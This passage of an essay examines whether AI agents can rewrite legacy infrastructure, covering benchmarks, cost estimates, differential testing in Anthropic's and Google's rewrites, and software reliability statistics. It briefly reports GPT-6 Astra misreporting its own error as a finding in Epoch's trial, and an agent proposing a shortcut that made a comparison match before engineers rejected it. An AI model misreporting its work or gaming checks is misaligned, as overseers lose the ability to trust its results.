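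*Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) tests agents on companies' unpublished codebases, which makes it much less likely that the models memorised the code in training. In one task, an invoicing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses that use it set their own rate, others need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and certain customers are exempt either way. The agent has to find out how the existing code handles each case and make a change that fits. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8 per cent of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 33.8 per cent, about twice the rate of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and Specific Labs has a commercial interest in showing that private code is difficult.

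OpenAI has measured how often agents finish tasks set by its own researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so some of this improvement may reflect better delegation. Success also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models, which is closer to infrastructure work.

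Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff by giving six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best models met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch applies to employees, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why this still counts as failure. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone has to catch a mistake like that before the rest of the work is useful. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer models had also failed to meet the employee standard.

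Most of Epoch's tasks have little to do with programming, and the models did better on clearly defined ones, including coding. The trial is relevant mainly because planning a migration is also open-ended. An agent that mistakes its own error for a discovery could do considerable damage if it were deciding which parts of an old system were safe to drop.

### Why time horizons don't settle the question

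A popular summary of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR has skilled people do a range of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve for the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*).

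Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The margin of error was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. Stronger models have come out since.

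With tests that split the work into small tasks, as Carlini's did, agents can complete a project much larger than their time horizon. Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 14.5 hours, wrote Carlini's C compiler, which would surely take one person far longer. Agents may therefore be able to do a large rewrite before the trend brings the horizon to the thousands of hours it would take a person.

Without them, the horizon is too optimistic, because infrastructure has to work far more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that it succeeded 80 per cent of the time on 15-minute tasks. These figures give a *β* of about 1. If the curve holds that far, the model would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds or less.

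METR's tasks also come with the information needed to do them. The people METR timed were mostly new to the code, and in a small comparison, Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. Much of what maintainers know about an old system isn't in any file, so a longer time horizon would not help an agent find it.

### Plans to replace C and C++

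Several organisations want to rewrite old software anyway, mostly for security. A large share of infrastructure software is written in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer, much as Zig did in Bun. Attackers can use the resulting errors to take over a machine. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70 per cent of the serious security faults in major products to such errors, most of which Rust prevents.

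In 2024, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust"). It funds research into tools that would automatically translate C into the kind of Rust a skilled programmer would write. It doesn't fund replacing any particular system.

Bradley and Sastry went further in *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal for the US government published by the Institute for Progress. They want a new organisation to use AI to move 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust by 2030, roughly three times the amount of actual code in the Linux kernel. They put the cost at about $100 million, or about a dollar a line.

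The best-known company target came from Galen Hunt, an engineer at Microsoft, who wrote in a December 2025 post that he wanted to remove every line of C and C++ from the company by 2030. His guiding goal was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". After the post attracted attention, Hunt clarified that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI. Toub's port of the Copilot runtime reached that rate if one counts only Toub's own hours. But the old runtime was in TypeScript, which manages memory for the programmer, so the agents didn't have to work out the memory rules that C leaves unstated.

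Google has had good results on Android by writing new code in Rust and similar languages and mostly leaving the old code alone. Vander Stoep and Rebert, in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), report that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's security faults in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. This happened because most such errors are in new or recently changed code, since people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. If that is generally true, replacing the oldest 50 million lines of code in the world would improve security much less than you would expect from replacing so much code.

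### What might 100 million lines cost?

The Great Refactor's target makes a convenient example. Suppose there are *N* lines to replace, that writing the replacement costs *w* for each old line, and that checking it costs *k* times as much as writing it. The total is then

*N* × *w* × (1 + *k*).

The 20 cents a line reported above for large projects is the cost per line of new code. Bun's agents cost about $165,000 and replaced 535,496 lines of Zig, or about 31 cents per line of old code. The total costs for 100 million lines are as follows.

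| Checking costs, as a multiple of writing | Total |
|---|---|
| 0 | $31 million |
| 1 | $62 million |
| 5 | $185 million |
| 20 | $647 million |
| 590 | $18 billion |

Bradley and Sastry's $100 million would be enough if checking the new code cost no more than about 2.2 times as much as writing it. Having people read it all once would cost well under that limit. If the code grew as much in translation as Bun did, there would be about 146 million new lines. At 400 lines an hour, reading them would take 364,000 hours, or about a year for 180 people. At $100 an hour, that would cost $36 million, only slightly more than the agents. A government could afford that if it could find 180 people with the right skills who were willing to spend a year reading machine-written Rust. But Bacchelli and Bird's study of Microsoft showed that one reading is a poor way to find deep faults.

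The last row uses SQLite's ratio of test code to library code, and assumes that a line of test costs as much to write as any other line. This is an extreme case, and a replacement could often reuse existing tests. Spending a lot on checking can still make sense when so much depends on the software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped millions of Windows computers around the world, and the insurer Parametrix estimated the direct cost to the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

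Bun's price probably also understates the cost of writing replacement software, because an old utility billing system may have no tests as thorough as Sumner's, and somebody would have to build them first. None of the totals include running two systems side by side, moving old data or retraining staff. Mathematical proof is a different way of checking and would have its own costs.

Writing the code may soon cost much less. At the price per line of Opus 4.7's copy of gotree, agents would write 100 million lines for $1.6 million. But the hours people spend checking the code would cost as much as before, and because checking makes up most of the total cost, cheaper agents would lower it only slightly.

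### What each side has to assume

The case that agents could rebuild infrastructure rests on how their results have improved. Within a few months of ProgramBench's release, agents went from solving nothing to passing most of the tests on most of the programs, without access to the source. With the source and a good test suite, Bun's agents needed eleven days. Old systems are still running, so a team can try any input on them and see what happens, and it can replace a large system one part at a time, as GitHub did. Agents also cost little compared with what governments and banks already spend on software. This case assumes that the old system, its source and its tests together reveal nearly everything the new system has to do.

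Sceptics doubt that assumption more than they doubt the agents' ability to write code. Bun's team still found 19 new faults after the agents' code had passed every test. These did little harm, because Bun is a tool for programmers and most of its users had not yet switched. The same number of faults in software that controls a power grid could do much more. The scores on Real-SWE suggest that agents still miss many company-specific rules, even when those rules can be found in the code. Sceptics are assuming that some of the behaviour the tests miss is important, and that operators can't easily find it by running the new system alongside the old one for a while before relying on it.

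Android's experience supports a different objection, that most old code is better left alone. But that objection depends on attackers finding old faults slowly. The Great Refactor assumes the opposite, that AI will make it cheap to search old code for weaknesses. If so, decades of use would offer much less protection than they have so far.

Agents can probably already replace many self-contained parts of infrastructure, such as libraries that read file formats or compress data, if the team has the source and thorough tests. This would cover a good part of the open-source code that Bradley and Sastry want to protect. There is much weaker evidence that agents could replace a payment network or a grid controller, where correct behaviour depends on timing, old records and promises to customers, and where nobody has a test suite like Bun's.

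## When can an old system be used to check its replacement?

The operators of a payment network may have no test suite like Bun's, but they have the old network, which handles real payments all day. They can send the same payments to a replacement and examine every difference in what the two systems do, a method called differential testing. The old network is the reference implementation, meaning that the team treats its behaviour as the standard.

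Differential testing saves much of the work of writing tests. To test the library's late fee in the ordinary way, someone first has to work out that three days should cost 75 cents. The old system will produce a fee for any pair of dates, so a team can compare the two systems on millions of cases without knowing the right answers, though the old system's answers may be wrong.

### How the comparison works

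Suppose agents have rewritten the library's whole lending system, and the library wants to compare the two versions before it switches.

1. The team gives the same input to both systems, such as a request to check in a book. Inputs can come from old records, from live use or from fuzzing, in which a program generates very many random or mutated inputs.
2. A comparison program records what each system does. This includes the output, such as the fee on the screen, and side effects such as changed records, emails and card payments.
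3. The program groups differences that seem to have the same cause. Ten thousand wrong fees may all come from one mistake about Sundays.
4. A person or an agent finds the cause of each group and repairs the new system, unless the old one turns out to be at fault.
5. The team runs the comparison again with old and new inputs, since a repair can break something else. It continues until the remaining differences are too rare or trivial to matter.

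In shadowing, engineers run the old and new systems on the same inputs from live use. Users get the old system's answer, and the new system's answer goes only to a program that compares the two, so mistakes in the new system do no harm. The inputs also include the odd things that real people do.

A single late fee calculation is easy to compare because the same dates always give the same result. Whole systems are harder to compare, and two correct versions can easily appear to disagree.

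| Difficulty | What could happen at the library | Common remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | each system draws lots for a popular book and picks a different borrower | record the old system's draw and give it to the new one |
| Time | the old system handles a return just before midnight and the new one just after, so the fees differ by 25 cents | give both systems the same clock reading |
| State | the old system marks a fee as paid before the new one looks up the balance | start both from identical copies of the records |
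| Actions that must happen once | both systems charge the borrower's card | let only the old system act, and record what the new one would have done |

Each remedy also leaves part of the new system untested. If the new system never charges a card during the comparison, a fault in the code that contacts the bank will stay hidden until after the switch.

### A week of writing and months of checking

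Anthropic dealt with most of these difficulties when it rewrote its Messages API, the fixed set of requests that customers' software and Anthropic's own apps mainly use to reach Claude. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. The company argues that checking code for a live system is harder than writing it, because users rely on quirks that the tests don't cover.

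Anthropic built the API in Python in 2023, when it did little more than pass requests to the model. By late 2025 it also had to check each request, convert it into the form the model reads, split it into tokens and screen it for safety. Python added overhead at every step, and traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、Claude APIをRustへ全面移行 CPU7割減、初版はClaudeが書く* (2026), engineers first rewrote only the part that interprets the model's output in Rust. This cut processor use by 8 to 10 per cent, but each token of an answer then had to cross between Python and Rust three times. The company decided the saving didn't justify the added complexity.

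For the full rewrite, the team began with about 700 existing integration tests, which run many parts of a system together. The tests depended on details of the Python code, so they had to change along with it. When the team audited the translated tests, it found more than 100 places where translation had weakened a check. In the library's case, a test that required exactly 75 cents might become one that accepts any positive amount, so incorrect code could pass. Sumner had avoided this problem with Bun, whose tests could run against the new version unchanged.

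The tests also covered too few situations. Twenty features that can each be on or off give 2^20 combinations, or 1,048,576. Running them all at one second each would take 12 days for a single model.

In April, the Rust version passed about 98 per cent of the tests. But when the team compared the two versions on production traffic, the text that the Rust version prepared for the model matched the Python version's only about a quarter of the time. One small fault can affect many requests, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of the code was wrong. For example, Python replaced emoji and some other characters with codes, so that a smiling face might become the twelve characters `\ud83d\ude00`, while Rust left them as they were. An ordinary program might reject text in the wrong form, but Claude accepts almost any text, so the only symptom could be a slightly different answer.

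Techkoll's *Anthropic flyttade Messages API till Rust och minskade CPU-användningen* (2026) lists three reasons Anthropic found the checking hard. The Python version kept changing during the work, Claude can answer the same question differently each time, and the company could not read its customers' requests.

Because the model's answers vary, Anthropic ran it only once for each request. The Python version served the customer as usual, and the team fed the same model output to the Rust version. If the two versions produced different responses, the model's randomness couldn't be the cause. Running the model once also kept requests from counting twice towards a customer's bill or usage limit.

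To keep customers' data private, the team recorded only the processing stage at which each difference appeared, its position in the text and its length. The same fault tends to produce the same pattern in these records, so the pattern can be used to identify the fault. For instance, if the Rust version left out a standard paragraph, the comparison would repeatedly show a gap of the same length, and nobody would need to see the text around it. However, the records give little idea of whether a difference matters to the customer.

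Every 10 to 30 minutes, a program sorted the differences by fingerprint. When it found a new kind, it alerted a coordinating Claude agent, which assigned another agent to investigate and opened a thread where engineers could follow the work. The assigned agent guessed at the cause and wrote its own request that reproduced the difference. It then changed the Rust code until the two versions agreed. Comparing the text prepared for the model took less than a second because it didn't require running the model. Engineers reviewed each fix before it went into the comparison on live traffic, which showed whether the fingerprint had disappeared.

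### The fix that matched but wasn't good enough

In mid-May, one of the largest remaining differences was that the Rust version left the description of the web search tool out of its instructions to the model. An agent proposed copying the description into a file for the Rust version to read. The outputs then matched, but the engineers rejected the fix. The finished version would have to get its descriptions from an internal service, as 日本時事新聞 explains, so the team would have to remove the shortcut before release. The copy would presumably also have gone out of date as soon as somebody edited the original.

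An automatic comparison can't catch this sort of problem because it checks only what the code does today. The engineers knew how the new version was supposed to fit in with the company's other services, but the outputs didn't show this.

The team recorded why it had rejected fixes and what the right approach was, so that later agents could read this. In June, Claude turned about 60 review comments into draft rules, which engineers edited and adopted. One rule was to copy Python's behaviour exactly instead of guessing at it. Claude then searched the existing Rust code and found seven more places that relied on guesses. To keep the two versions consistent, the team added a check that prompted anyone who changed the Python code to deal with the Rust code as well.

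Anthropic moved general traffic to the Rust version in September, without taking the service down or pausing work on new features. Each request now uses about 70 per cent less processor time, and the median wait for the first token of an answer has fallen by about 20 per cent, measured on requests from Claude Code customers. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) contrasts the one week of coding with the months of testing and human review that followed.

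These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agents that did the work, and neither of the two improvements is a measure of correctness. But the contrast between the two April figures is good evidence that the comparison was worth doing, because it is unflattering to the company. A team that had relied on the 98 per cent figure would have released a version that often gave the model different text from before.

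### Thirty million GIFs

The method works best on programs without the Messages API's complications. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library that reads GIF images, in Rust. Giflib has only about 3,000 lines, and the same file should always produce the same picture.

According to 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, Google engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils asked the company's Gemini model to translate the C code into equivalent Rust. They kept the names of the functions that other programs call, so those programs could use the new version without changes. People had to correct the parts that dealt with pointers, which are addresses of data in memory. Rust needs explicit rules about which part of a program releases the memory at an address, and its compiler can't check what a calling C program does with an address it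 receives.

The team then decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both versions and checked that the pictures matched bit for bit. Gemini helped fix the differences. The team also fuzzed both versions for six days, trying 200 million inputs, or about 67,000 for each line of the original C. Real files mostly test whether the new version handles everyday use, while fuzzing also produces broken files of the kind an attacker might send.

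The fuzzing uncovered two faults in the old C library. The library mishandled an unusual case when decompressing images, and an earlier patch had introduced an error that let it write outside its reserved memory. Security researchers outside Google later reported the second fault publicly, but by then Google had replaced the C version in its production systems.

Google found the Rust version about as fast as the C version. It was confident enough in Rust's memory protection to stop decoding images in sandboxes (restricted environments), and this reduced the longest delays. I'd be more cautious about removing the sandboxes.

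The Rust compiler gives the least protection to the code that exchanges addresses with C programs, and a sandbox would limit the damage from a mistake there. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) also stresses that AI translations like this one need continuing human oversight.

Few programs are as self-contained as giflib, so engineers often have to extract a piece of a larger system before they can compare it with its replacement. Runtime Verification did this with Linux kernel code that had contained a serious security fault. The original code counts the items it expects, reserves enough memory for that number and then fills the memory in. The fault occurred because the count did not match what was filled in. The engineers kept the counting step in the extracted code, because the fault could never have occurred in their test if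 they had just given the code plenty of memory. They also labelled every place where the Rust version deliberately departed from the C, so that others could check those decisions.

### When the old answer is wrong

Differential testing can find faults in an old system only when the new one behaves differently. If agents faithfully translate the late-fee function, including the fault that produces negative fees, the two versions will agree and the test will pass.

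Anthropic's rule about copying Python exactly also makes the old system's bugs part of the standard for the new one. It is probably still the right rule during a migration. If agents improve things as they translate, there may be thousands of differences, and people have to decide whether each one is an improvement or a mistake. A team can instead make the new system match the old one first, then fix the old bugs one at a time.

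Some of these decisions are easy. For example, nobody wants an image library to write outside its own memory. Others depend on what users have come to expect, as with the library's free week in December.

Software engineers call this problem Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. The law holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its developers promise in the documentation. Joel Spolsky gives an example in another essay from 2000. The game SimCity had a bug that made it read memory it had already released. The bug did no harm on older versions of Windows, which happened to leave that memory alone, but it made the game fail on test versions of Windows 95. Microsoft added code to Windows 95 that detected SimCity and delayed the release of memory while the game was running.

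A comparison can protect this kind of accidental behaviour only if the behaviour is recorded. Suppose the library's old system happens to list overdue books alphabetically, and a volunteer's spreadsheet relies on that order. The team may well set the comparison program to ignore list order, because otherwise it produces thousands of false alarms. The spreadsheet will then break after the switch. Speed can cause similar trouble, since a program that has always waited a second for an answer may fail when it gets one immediately.

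### Inputs that never came up

Live traffic contains many strange requests, but a comparison covers only the ones that arrive while it is running. If a certain kind of request makes up a fraction *p* of the traffic, and the team compares *n* requests chosen at random, the chance of seeing that kind at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a request comes up once in a million times, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10 per cent after 100,000 comparisons and 95 per cent after three million. A busy service can reach three million quickly, but a small library might need decades.

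Requests don't arrive at random, either. A comparison that runs from April to September will never include the free week in December, however much traffic it covers. If the library kept the records, it could replay last December's returns with both systems' clocks set to the right dates. It can't do this for events that have never happened, such as a change in the law or the simultaneous failure of two machines. Engineers can sometimes stage such an event on copies of both systems, but only if someone has anticipated it.

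### Nothing to compare with

An old system is most useful as a check when it still runs, the team can copy its inputs, and the replacement is supposed to do the same things. OpenAI's internal product had no earlier version to check against.

Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer tool curl, argues that a rewrite owes a great deal to the program it copies. Agents have recently produced two versions of curl in Rust, one of which cost $8,600 according to its makers. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) responds that writing code once was never the hard part. The models had trained on curl's code for years, and they could draw on its extensive documentation, thousands of test cases and hundreds of open-source programs that use it. Curl itself took many decisions, a long time and a great deal of user feedback to develop. Stenberg has an obvious interest in the value of that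 work, but his argument also applies to the Messages API. Anthropic's agents could find out what the API should do from the Python version, which incorporated three years of engineers' responses to real customers.

A new program can sometimes be partly checked against an older one. Sumner started Bun, for example, as a line-for-line port of part of an older tool called esbuild. But comparing the two can check only the features they share.

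Even a successful replacement soon changes in ways that the old system cannot be used to check. In a separate post about code migrations, Anthropic observes that a rewrite with 90 per cent of the old behaviour used to leave a team worse off than when it started, after quarters or years of maintaining two codebases. Now, the company argues, the worst outcome is that the team deletes the new code and tries again. That is true until the team switches to the new system. After that, customers' records may exist only in the new system, and going back could mean losing some of them. Once engineers add a feature to the new system alone, the old one has nothing to compare it with, so they will need another way to check it.

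## How much can testing show about a system too large to read?

Once engineers add features that no older version had, they depend mostly on tests. Tests can't cover every input, but simple statistics can give an upper limit on how often a program that passes them is likely to fail.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in real use. A team picks *n* inputs at random, in the same proportions as real use, and runs the program on each. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of them fails is

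(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A program with a high failure rate would need a lot of luck to get through. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would give a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they can't rule out therefore satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

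If a library checks 1,000 late fees and finds no mistakes, up to 3 fees in 1,000 may still be wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same calculation to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a 3 per cent risk of it.

### A billion hours without a failure

People can tolerate a few mistakes from a late-fee program, but not from some other software. The best-known standard comes from civil aviation, which requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 airliners would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). To show by testing alone that a program meets the standard,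 a team would need to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) found that faster testing helps with systems that seldom have to act. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing might take about 16 months. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so there is little waiting time to cut.

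A team could also fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair, and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If the trend continued, the team would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation standard. The 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence.

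Their last candidate was redundancy, in which several versions of a program run together and vote on each answer. This can give very high reliability if the versions fail independently. But if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would predict, a century of testing would probably not reveal the problem.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking how long a program's good record is likely to last. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

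*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours has to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing, unless they had good reason to trust it beforehand.

A good track record gives only limited reassurance. By a similar calculation, if a way of building software has worked on all of *n* past projects, the chance that it works on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A team whose agents have completed eight flawless rewrites should still allow a 10 per cent chance that the ninth has a serious problem. Even this estimate assumes that the ninth project resembles the first eight.

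Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often are found and fixed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

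Software can still be extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the engineers could learn this only by running the switches for years. Where waiting isn't acceptable, it is safer to rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers were to assume that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 emergencies, and to install separate safety mechanisms. A team can test for that failure rate with about 30,000 simulated emergencies.

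Computers have since become much faster, so some teams can now simulate billions of runs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit is then how far people can trust the testing equipment and the test oracle. Three billion runs without a recorded failure are weak evidence if the oracle would have accepted a wrong answer.

Proof can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, consider a program that a team has proved correct on all but a thousandth of the inputs it receives in use. To show a failure rate below one in a billion, the team needs three million clean runs on the remaining inputs instead of three billion on the full range of inputs. The calculation assumes that the team knows exactly how often each kind of input occurs.

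### Software that changes every day

The 3/*n* bound applies to one version of a program, used in one way. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) explains that a change in the software, hardware, settings or surroundings can invalidate a claim about reliability. A team that releases a new version every day therefore has to start counting *n* from zero with each release.

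If a payment service handles ten million payments in a day without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is three in ten million payments, or three a day. A busier service has a lower bound per payment but handles more payments, so its upper bound is also three failures a day. If agents change the service every hour, each version runs for only an hour, and an hour without a failure gives an upper bound of three failures an hour.

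Starting from zero seems too strict, since most of the code is the same as yesterday. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much confidence can carry over. If the old version fails with probability *p* and an engineer is *c* certain that the new one is no worse, the expected failure rate of the new version could be as high as

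1 − *c*(1 − *p*).

If the old version fails once in a million times and an engineer is 99 per cent sure the new one is at least as good, the formula puts the new version's chance of failure at about 1 in 100. Nearly all of that comes from the 1 per cent of doubt, because the formula assumes that a new version which isn't as good fails every time. A few tests would rule out a version that bad, but they would be much less able to rule out one that had become slightly worse. That is a realistic worry, because the fixes Carlini's agents made to the C compiler kept breaking things that had worked.

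The way people use the software may change too, so tests that matched last year's customers can give a misleading failure rate for this year's. The runs may also not be independent. For example, a service that slowly uses up its memory could pass a million short tests that each start fresh, then stop on its twentieth day of running. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

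### Looking for crashes

Testers can find more faults by choosing inputs that are likely to cause trouble instead of imitating real use. But a clean result then no longer gives the 3/*n* bound, because the inputs don't match what users do.

The original form of fuzzing, from 1990, feeds a program random data to see whether it crashes or hangs. Testers call this black-box fuzzing because it ignores what happens inside the program. It is easy to set up, but most random data fails the program's first checks. If a program accepts only files that begin with the four characters GIF8, random bytes will pass about once in 4.3 billion tries.

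Coverage-guided fuzzing gets further by recording which parts of the program run:

1. A special compiler adds code to the program that records each piece as it executes.
2. The tester supplies a few sample inputs, known as seeds.
3. The fuzzer makes a small random change to one of them and runs the program on the result.
4. If the program executes a piece of code that it hadn't reached before, the fuzzer saves the new input and makes further changes to it later.

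If the program checks the four characters one at a time, the fuzzer can save an input that gets the first one right and then work on the second. Each character takes about 256 tries once the fuzzer is changing the right byte. The fuzzer is therefore good at reaching obscure code that handles damaged files, where memory errors often occur.

Both kinds of fuzzing usually have a very weak oracle. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) notes that a crash is reliable evidence of a fault, but many faults cause no crash. A fuzzer could run the late-fee function on millions of early returns, get a negative fee every time and report no faults.

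It is also hard to know what bugs remain after a long fuzzing campaign without a crash. *STADS* (2018) borrows a method from ecology, treating each new path through the program as a new species. It uses the rate of recent discoveries to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal another. In one campaign, the estimate was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. But a new path may be harmless, and a path the fuzzer has already seen may fail on different data. The fuzzer's choices also depend on what it has already found, which complicates the statistics. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites work by Böhme and colleagues showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs.

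Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that this method doesn't work for estimating how many vulnerabilities fuzzing has missed, because testers often can't tell whether two crashes have the same cause, and the samples aren't independent. It concludes that a fuzzing campaign that finds nothing provides little or no evidence about the weaknesses that remain. That seems right as a warning against estimating their number, though most engineers would reasonably trust a file reader more after a week of fuzzing finds nothing.

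### Stating what must always be true

Property-based testing gives random tests a better way to judge whether a result is correct. The programmer writes down rules that every result must obey, and a tool generates inputs and looks for one whose result breaks a rule. Koen Claessen and John Hughes made the method popular with their tool QuickCheck in 2000.

For the late fee, a programmer might say that the fee is never negative, never exceeds ten dollars, and never falls when the borrower keeps the book another day. The first early return the tool tries will produce a negative fee and break the first of these rules. The tool then looks for a simpler example of the same failure, and may reduce a return 8,312 days early to a return one day early.

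The method can check millions of cases because nobody has to work out the right fee for each pair of dates. But it finds only faults that break a rule. If an agent counts the due date as the first late day, every late borrower pays 25 cents too much, yet the function obeys all three rules. A fourth rule, that a book returned on its due date incurs no fee, would catch the mistake, but somebody has to think of it. Random inputs can also miss a fault that occurs for only a handful of values, which a proof would catch.

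Some programs have quite strong natural rules. For instance, a program that compresses a file should be able to restore it exactly. It is much harder to think of a rule for whether an online shop recommends the right products.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, it has noticed the fault. The first section's only test for the late fee, which expects 75 cents for three days, does fairly well:

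| Planted fault | Fee for three days | Does the test notice? |
|---|---|---|
| adds the two dates instead of subtracting | 1,000 cents | yes |
| charges 26 cents a day | 78 cents | yes |
| takes the larger amount instead of the smaller | 1,000 cents | yes |
| raises the limit to 1,001 cents | 75 cents | no |

The last row shows that no test reaches the ten-dollar limit. Adding a second test, for a book 60 days late, fixes this. The method could also have exposed the kind of weakened test that Anthropic found after translating its API tests, because a test that accepts any positive fee would detect none of the four faults.

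The two tests now catch every planted fault, but the function still calculates a negative fee for books returned early. The tool planted faults by making small changes to existing code, whereas the negative fee comes from a missing line. *Mutation Analysis* nevertheless argues that the number of unnoticed planted faults is the best available guide to how many real ones remain, if real faults are about as small as the planted ones. That number can be used to rank one set of tests above another, but it doesn't show how many real faults remain.

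Testing with planted faults takes a lot of computer time on a large system. Planting one fault for every ten lines of a million-line program requires 100,000 runs of the tests, or nearly two years of computer time at ten minutes a run. Some planted faults don't change what the program does, so a person or an agent has to identify and exclude them.

### Ten utilities rebuilt from their manuals

Barton Miller, who helped invent fuzzing, has used it to compare code written by agents with code written by people. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents rebuild ten standard Linux utilities in C from the user manuals and, where available, public test suites. The agents could not read the original source or run the original programs.

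Each project began with a checklist of documented features and tests for them. Agents then designed the program, wrote it, compared it with the manual, and searched it for security flaws. The researchers banned fuzzing during development so that it would remain an independent test.

They then fuzzed the agents' versions and the latest human-written ones in the same way. The black-box tests used 4,280 random inputs, some as large as 100 megabytes, with randomly chosen command-line options. The coverage-guided tests used the tool AFL++, and some ran for days. AFL++ couldn't run `less`, which needs an interactive terminal. The researchers traced every failure to its cause and counted each cause once per version.

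| Program | Purpose | Lines, human / agents | Human-written version | Agents' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cat` | prints files | 1,583 / 439 | none | none |
| `dash` | runs typed commands | 10,416 / 12,662 | 2 crashes | none |
| `dc` | calculates | 2,809 / 2,572 | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| `grep` | searches text | 8,089 / 4,428 | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| `less` | shows text by the page | 17,517 / 19,582 | 3 crashes | none |
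| `make` | builds software | 15,158 / 14,378 | 1 crash | none |
| `ptx` | makes word indexes | 3,123 / 1,582 | 1 crash, 1 hang | 1 crash, 1 hang |
| `strings` | finds text in other files | 991 / 889 | none | none |
| `tac` | prints lines in reverse | 2,140 / 412 | 1 crash, 1 hang | none |
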